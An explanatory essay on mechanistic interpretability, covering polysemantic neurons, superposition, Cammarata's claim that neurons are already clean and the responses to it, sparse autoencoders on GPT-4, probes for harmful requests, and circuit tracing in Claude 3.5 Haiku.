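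In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe large language models as "black-box" systems and name BERT and Llama 2 alongside GPT-4. Anyone could download the weights of BERT and Llama 2, and BERT is tiny by today's standards. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding these models to their internal complexity and vast training data.

Open models are now a much fairer test of how much secrecy matters than they were in 2023, when they were arguably too weak. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach the task lengths of closed ones about 4.4 months later, so researchers can download models far more capable than GPT-4 was. Mozilla has an interest in the success of open models, but even if the lag were several times as long, current open models would be far ahead of GPT-4. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless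 found that many behaviours still have no full explanation. Research on internal mechanisms requires access to them, so this finding concerns models whose internals researchers could examine.

The effect of keeping training data secret is harder to test, because few developers release their data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all publish weights, but each scored below the average on the transparency index. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of its model, and IBM is the only company in the index that describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But none of the index's 100 indicators measures whether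 a developer can explain how its model arrives at an answer, so a company could score 100 without being able to do so.

Secrecy therefore explains what outsiders don't know about GPT-4's size, data and updates, and it kept them from experimenting on the model. But OpenAI's own staff couldn't explain how the model works either, so secrecy doesn't explain that part of the gap.

Openness does make the research possible. Researchers outside OpenAI could find the step that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" because GPT-2's weights are public, and another team can repeat the experiment years later because a downloaded model doesn't change. If the training data is also public, researchers can check whether it contains a particular passage. Finding out which parts of the data gave a model an ability is harder, because it takes the repeated retraining that the Renmin group described, which is just as expensive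 when the data is public.

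## Why can researchers not simply read a model's neurons?

Anyone can record what GPT-2's neurons do, but going through them one at a time to write down what each one responds to would be slow. The largest version, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At one minute per neuron, a researcher would need about two and a half years of full-time work. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, which would take 38 years.

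A program can do much of the work of reading neurons, so a model's size alone would not make it impossible. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record a neuron's activation on every token, and pull out the passages where the activation was highest. If every passage is about dogs, the neuron presumably has something to do with dogs. But the passages often seem to have nothing in common.

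### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. In 2020 a group that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, both then at OpenAI, described a neuron in it that fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

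A polysemantic neuron is poor evidence about what a model is doing. When the cat-and-car neuron is active, a researcher can't tell from that neuron alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them applies to all 25 possible pairings, and its value doesn't show which of them matter. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), polysemantic neurons were a significant barrier for the researchers who first tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1.

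The word "apparently" in the definition matters because whether two things seem related depends partly on what the observer knows. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that becomes more active when a physical system gets warmer, and also when two separate pockets of gas mix. An observer who knew only about temperature would call the neuron polysemantic, but a physicist would recognise that it responds to entropy, which rises in both cases.

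### Five features in two numbers

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons, called superposition, that most of the field came to accept. A feature is a property of the text or picture that the model represents internally, such as "this is about a dog". On the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this is useful. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could handle at most 1,000 concepts, and it would use up many of those on details such as a dog's face or one unusual-looking dog.

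The post illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons, and those numbers are small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store five features: cat, invoice, violin, snow and France. It gives each feature a direction in a plane, an arrow of length 1, and spaces the five arrows evenly, 72 degrees apart. To record that a feature is active, the model adds that feature's arrow to its state. To check for a feature, it multiplies the state by the feature's arrow, number by number, and adds up the results. For two arrows of length 1, this reading is the cosine of the angle between them:

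reading = cos(angle)

An arrow's dot product with itself is 1. Its dot product is 0.31 with a neighbour, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 with each of the two arrows on the far side, 144 degrees away.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when only cat is active | Reading when cat and invoice are active | Reading when cat and violin are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Invoice | 72° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
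| Violin | 144° | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Snow | 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| France | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only "cat" is active, "invoice" and "France" each give a false reading of 0.31. A neuron can remove these false readings with a threshold. It subtracts 0.31 from the reading and outputs zero if the result is negative, which leaves only "cat" above zero. The threshold also works when two neighbouring features are active, because each raises the other's reading and the absent features all read below zero.

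When "cat" and "violin" are both present, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, because they are not neighbours. "Invoice" is absent, but it lies between them, so it gains 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. The threshold then removes "cat" and "violin" and keeps only "invoice". No other threshold would help, because any threshold low enough to keep the two present features would also keep the absent one.

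This happens more often when features are active more often, so packing works only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide about once in 1,000 tokens, and about half of those coincidences are between neighbours and harmless. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide on 81% of tokens, and the scheme is close to useless.

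GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 dimensions, compared with a plane's two. Two directions picked at random in that space typically give a reading of only about 0.009 against each other (1 divided by the square root of 12,288). These false readings still add up, growing roughly with the square root of the number of active features. With 100 features active, they total about 0.09, which a threshold can remove. With 3,000 active, they total about 0.5 and are hard to distinguish from real readings. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model seems well suited to representing more features than it has dimensions.

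If the two numbers in the example are two neurons, the first has the value 1 for "cat", 0.31 for "invoice" and "France", and −0.81 for "violin" and "snow". It responds to all five features, and the passages that activate it most would be about cats, invoices and France. Each feature still has its own direction, but only the direction for "cat" lines up with a neuron. This is why many researchers stopped studying neurons and began to train sparse autoencoders, second networks that try to recover the features from the activations.

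Elhage and colleagues found superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with known features. Their result shows that a network can learn to pack features in this way, and under what conditions, but it doesn't show that superposition explains a given polysemantic neuron in a language model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. For example, two neurons can represent two features without superposition, yet both neurons will respond to both features if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons.

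### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In 2023 OpenAI tried to automate the reading of neurons, using GPT-4 to interpret those in GPT-2 XL. The project, which Cammarata had started, used a three-step procedure.

1. In the explaining step, GPT-4 received passages of text together with one neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. In the simulating step, GPT-4 saw only that explanation and some further passages, and guessed the neuron's activation on every token.
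3. In the scoring step, a program compared the guesses with the neuron's real activations. The score was the correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The second and third steps partly get around the problem Zhao and colleagues raised, that researchers have no correct explanations to check against. A good explanation should let its reader predict what the neuron does on new text, so researchers can test it without knowing the true explanation.

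*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity, as measured by the square of the correlation.

A polysemantic neuron can fail the test even when GPT-4's explanation is partly right. Suppose a neuron responds equally often and equally strongly to two rare, unrelated things, and GPT-4 describes one perfectly but misses the other. The guesses are right on half of the neuron's activity, and the explanation accounts for just under half of the variation, which is too little to pass. If the neuron has three such meanings and GPT-4 describes only one, the explanation accounts for about a third.

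But a low score can have other causes. GPT-4 may have overlooked a simple pattern, or found it and then guessed badly in the simulation. The neuron may also respond to something that English has no short phrase for. The 1.7% figure depends on both the neurons and the method, but many readers took it as a fact about the neurons alone.

Later methods try to separate the two. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents together propose explanations, split a neuron's behaviour into separate components, and revise each description against the neuron's actual activations, so the behaviour doesn't have to fit a single summary. The paper reports success on three open models. A list of components can describe a polysemantic neuron correctly, but it doesn't explain why those components share a neuron.

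### "Neural networks are already clean"

Cammarata later moved to Goodfire, an American interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026 he took back much of what he had helped to establish, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers in the field, himself included, had misread their best evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata began with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He had seen its images hundreds of times but, by his own account, quoted at length in *I Can See Everything*, had never spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. When he did, he saw a V, because the front of a car tapers in the same way as a cat's face. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.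 The effect of rounded shapes is the most persuasive evidence that the neuron detects a V, because a neuron that had merely stored cats and cars together would not be expected to react against them.

Cammarata proposes replacing the idea of superposition with a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to anyone who saw only the finished neuron, but each step in its development made sense.

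The two accounts differ on which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons puts unrelated things in the same one because they rarely occur together, so the grouping is close to arbitrary. Under recursive generalization, the things in a neuron are related, if only through the neuron's history. The accounts also differ in what they predict for small networks. Superposition predicts that these networks, which have fewer neurons, should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones instead have coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds.

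Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He now blames flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem worse. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size, he judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This shows that a network of that size can do the same job without tangled neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because the improved network has different neurons. Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He says they were spreading into neighbouring territory.

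*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* had reached a more conventional conclusion two years earlier. It used sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. That result is consistent with both accounts, because a neuron for V shapes also responds to cats and cars, and a method that looks for narrower features could separate them.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is mostly neurons that seemed arbitrary until he examined them more closely. One neuron in a leading model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed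 that it was often active just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the text before each token.

Such cases show that a quick look at a neuron's top passages can make the neuron seem much more disordered than it is. Readers need counts to judge how common the disorder is, because authors pick their examples and a determined person can find a common thread in many random collections.

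### What the percentages count

In his essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

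A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons hardly ever go far below zero, so for practical purposes they have one side. Qwen3 and many other recent models use a different kind of neuron, which multiplies two sums together:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the token's vector, g and u are two lists of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron pushes the model's state in one direction or in exactly the opposite one. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text.

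Counting poles separately is reasonable for such neurons, but it is more lenient. A neuron whose positive side responds to Canada and whose negative side responds to recipes counts as two clean poles, whereas in the 2023 project, one explanation would have had to cover the whole neuron. If 90% of poles were clean and the two sides of a neuron were independent, both sides would be clean in 81% of neurons.

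*I Can See Everything* argues that the 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026, which many reports compare, do not measure the same thing.

| | OpenAI's 2023 project | Cammarata's later sample | Cammarata's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Requirement | GPT-4's explanation accounts for over half of the variation in activity | One main meaning | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
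| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first two columns are the fairer comparison because both describe GPT-2 XL, which has not changed since 2023. The whole difference between 1.7% and 70% therefore comes from better tools and a different requirement, and nobody has separated the two effects. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. The remaining increase from 70% to 90% might come from cleaner neurons in newer models, or only from the switch to poles.

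Cammarata warns against relying on the figure. He explains in a footnote that it depends on the threshold for "one thing", and especially on whether weak activations count. The neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations in the sets he has examined more closely, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He says he kept a single number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

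### Is one main job enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Cammarata counts its triggers as related because he knows how one grew out of another, but that history is little help in predicting the neuron's behaviour. A researcher who knows that the neuron detects "iy" would not guess that it also fires on "do it yourself", and would need a list of its other triggers, just as for a neuron whose triggers are unrelated. The history does give some reason to expect that the list will be short and its items will make sense.

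Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, even if they can make sense of some of it. In his deliberately absurd example, relayed by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Even a perfect description of each neuron leaves out what combinations of them do. Knowing a neuron's main role may be enough to predict a model's usual behaviour, but to rule something out, a researcher also needs to account for the weak activations, the rare offshoots and the few per cent of poles that nobody understands.

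Reactions to the essay split roughly by profession. An observer quoted in *I Can See Everything* noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. One OpenAI employee wrote that it might go down as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. None of this shows whether the neurons are clean, but it is a reason to give the specialists' cooler reaction more weight than the volume of praise. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response to the essay, also acknowledges that Cammarata may be right about his discovery but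 wrong about what it means.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published its promised technical paper on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and made a more careful claim than the essay. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. But they think most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, and that neurons with several roles have only a few. One neuron, for instance, is mostly about Colorado but has a rare second role for tornadoes.

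They also asked what the neuron does in the model, including which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than whether the passages that activate it look alike. This is a sensible response to the argument over what counts as "one thing", because it replaces a judgement about meanings with facts about connections that other people can check.

The model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. In the first of their three main results, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, Cammarata has better reason to judge neurons mainly by their strong ones. But a small average rise can hide a large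 effect on rare inputs, which are the ones that matter to someone trying to rule out a behaviour.

The other results concern neurons' roles and the descriptions AI agents wrote of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only sounds right. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off.

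The tests guard against a clever observer finding a pattern where there is none, because a made-up pattern would not predict new text. They also improve on the 2023 project because the repair test measures whether the description captures what affects the model's output. However, a judging model that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judging model is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 ordinary passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag almost 5,000 others.

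Other researchers had also been moving back towards neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If that holds, one practical reason for training a second network is weaker than it seemed.

Two weeks after the Goodfire paper, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what a neuron adds to the model's state as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. It looks like a typical polysemantic neuron if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".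 An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone reading neurons, but it is narrower in scope than Cammarata's 90% figure. A neuron always adds the same vector, varying only its strength and sign, so its output can vary much less than its inputs. Researchers can therefore know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing every situation in which it will.

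Researchers have also revisited the old finding that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Because no single neuron holds the fact, a researcher has to interpret several together.

A more practical test of an explanation is whether people can use it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons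 therefore look useful for predicting and changing behaviour, but a detector that misses more than a trained classifier can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but asks how far these findings apply beyond the text researchers happen to use. Interpretability, the commentator notes, began partly as a way to anticipate problems in situations nobody had tried. A 2021 study cited by Shone and Dunlap had already found that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. The commentator also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can say whether the methods work on models with secret architectures, such as GPT-4.

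The first outside check of Goodfire's numbers, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, appeared on 28 November 2026 and covers only the claim about weak activations. Its pseudonymous author, inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep for each token. Goodfire's 7.8% excludes the tested model's shared expert, which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% if all of them are ranked together.

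Models without experts needed a larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This agrees with Goodfire's picture in that a bigger model relies on a smaller fraction of its neurons at any moment. inneratom-ai also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Sorting did account for much of the effect in two such models, but neither was the one Goodfire studied. The post is a first effort from an unknown group, which invites Goodfire to point out mistakes. A separate study, in which people or programs would label neurons to test the 90% figure directly, had been announced but not published.

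The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest does, but it has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 286,000 of them, against 14,000 in the smallest. The count also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families. At a minute per neuron, the researcher in the GPT-2 XL example would need over two years to read the neurons behind a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model, even if each had a clear meaning, and would still have to work out how they act on one another.

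## How far can researchers trace what a model computes?

If a model stores its features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, researchers have to recover those directions before they can interpret anything inside the model. For several years most of the field tried to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate, much simpler network that takes a vector from inside a language model and breaks it down into a short list of features. Later methods try to show how one feature leads to another, and so how the model gets from a question to an answer.

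### Rewriting a vector as a short list

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares the vector with a very large number of candidate features and gives each one a score. A rule keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the surviving features in proportion to their scores. A training program measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, adjusts the weights to reduce the gap, and moves on to the next vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, wrote this as

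z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and z is the list of scores, nearly all of them zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores, and training sets the W's and b.

Researchers do not choose which concepts the autoencoder's features represent. Because the autoencoder is limited to a few features per token, it can rebuild vectors well only if its features capture patterns that recur across many texts. People or other language models then label each feature based on the passages that activate it, as they do with neurons.

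Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active features less directly. They set only negative scores to zero and added a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term is a penalty equal to the sum of all the scores times λ, a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking every score, including those of features that are present, so the measured strengths of those features come out too low. TopK needs no penalty, so it avoids this problem.

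An autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well and still identify the wrong features. Suppose one has learned all five directions perfectly in the invented model that stored five features in two numbers, and may keep one feature per token. When only "cat" is active, it keeps "cat" and rebuilds the vector exactly. When "cat" and "violin" are both active, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow, 0.62 long, that points exactly along "invoice". The autoencoder therefore keeps "invoice" with a score of 0.62 and again rebuilds the vector exactly, so its loss is zero even though "invoice" wasn't active. The match is exact because the five arrows lie in a plane, but even in a larger space, the loss measures only the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

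In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. They could therefore check the results against the true features, which Zhao and colleagues had found missing for real models. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so the 9% is not an estimate for GPT-4. The result does show that an autoencoder can fail badly at its main task.

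### Sixteen million features from GPT-4

Gao and colleagues had access to GPT-4's activations and trained autoencoders on them. They used the running vector from five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected it to hold many features before it became specialized for predicting the next token. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Large autoencoders often have dead features, which stop activating during training. Up to 90% of features were dead in some of the team's tests, but with two changes to the training, only 7% were dead in the largest autoencoder.

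To measure how much the features missed, the researchers replaced the real vector with the rebuilt one and let GPT-4's remaining layers finish the calculation. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly six times as many as GPT-3's training took, so the altered GPT-4 was still a capable model by the standards of 2020. But replacing the vector at just one layer removed much of GPT-4's advantage over a model trained with far less computation, because the 16 million features failed to rebuild part of the vector.

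The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using its reconstruction with the damage from replacing the vector with zeros. Using zeros harms the model's performance so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training computation.

Many features showed patterns that a person could recognise quickly, but a large share of the team's randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. A label can also be too broad. One feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scored well under the method OpenAI had used for neurons in 2023, because that method gave too little weight to false alarms. The team also used passages of only 64 tokens, a few sentences each, which it thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting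 behaviour.

Anthropic applied the technique to its Claude 3 Sonnet model in the same year. Gao and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's autoencoders had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. The public knows the work mainly through Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought the bridge into its answers on almost any subject.

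In Golden Gate Claude, a researcher deliberately changed the model's behaviour using a feature chosen by its label. Labelled features are much less useful for ruling out that a model is computing something, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

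### A simpler tool did better

Smaller errors and cleaner labels are of little use unless they help with something people want to do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. The task was to detect harmful requests from users, and the model was Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion weights.

The competing method was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is:

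score = w · x + b

The vector x comes from inside the model, and training on labelled examples sets one weight in w for each number in x. The researchers compared this probe with others that used only a few autoencoder features. They expected the restricted probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with few inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

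The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model only to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single feature could not fit even its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

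The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what this shows. In his view, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better, so the experiment tested an idea about classifiers more than it tested autoencoders. Smith's team replied that a gap this large implies that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. Marks's objection applies less to another of their results. They trained an ordinary probe, with no limit on its inputs, on the rebuilt vectors instead of the real ones, and it also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests because the autoencoder had lost information that the task needed.

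The autoencoder did help the team notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and they fixed the data before running the comparison. They thought they could have found these flaws without it, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simple methods could spot such flaws. It also found that autoencoders beat other probing methods on some datasets, but that adding them to those methods gave no consistent gain.

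Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, though they kept using them as a tool. In December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change at Google DeepMind. Nanda's team no longer aimed to understand a model completely and now chose problems where it could measure progress on today's systems.

Marks thought the people with the most reason to change their minds were those who had hoped for what he calls enumerative safety, an account of a model so exhaustive and accurate that it could support guarantees. He had never expected that much himself. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. This is a sensible standard for predicting what a model will do and changing it deliberately, but meeting it would not let researchers rule things out, at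 least not by listing everything in the model.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) went further and argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field was built on a flawed assumption. The negative results on autoencoders don't support such a broad conclusion, and research Anthropic published two months earlier is evidence against it.

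### A readable stand-in for the model

A list of active features does not show how the features affect one another. Two companion papers published on 27 March 2025 tried to trace these effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that Anthropic was then selling.

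The method starts by building a replacement model. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, so it can describe a vector but can't take over a calculation. A transcoder reads what goes into a feed-forward step and predicts what comes out, using sparse features in place of the step's neurons. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues built, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones:

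a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the running vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the feed-forward step. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

This copy of the model is rough. For a small test model with 18 layers, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens by covering only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these tokens can't be trusted to explain it.

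The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add back the exact error at every step and reuse the attention patterns that the original model computed for that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two compute it in the same way.

From the repaired copy, a program draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each line between two features has a strength:

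edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The value of the line from a source feature s to a target feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight with which it feeds t. With attention fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of the values of the lines leading into it, so researchers can work out how much each source contributed.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines between its nodes. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines remain. The researchers then group features with related roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough, and draw a small diagram of the groups.

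Researchers treat the diagram as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in that model. They then check whether the other groups and the answer change as the diagram predicts. For example, Haiku correctly gives "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

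### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows several calculations running side by side, whereas a child at school would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

One path deals only with the last digits. Some features respond to a number that ends in 6 and others to a number that ends in 9. Together they activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in an addition table and promotes sums that end in 5. Other paths respond to the approximate size of the numbers, one around 30 and the other around 59, and promote sums near 92. The paths combine near the end of the network to produce 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

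The entries in the addition table look like a detour, because one might expect a feature that simply fires when two numbers add up to 5. A short argument shows why a single step can't produce one. Such a feature adds a contribution from each number and fires if the total T is above zero. Because the contributions just add up,

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive. The feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A model built from such units needs an intermediate step, which the pair features provide.

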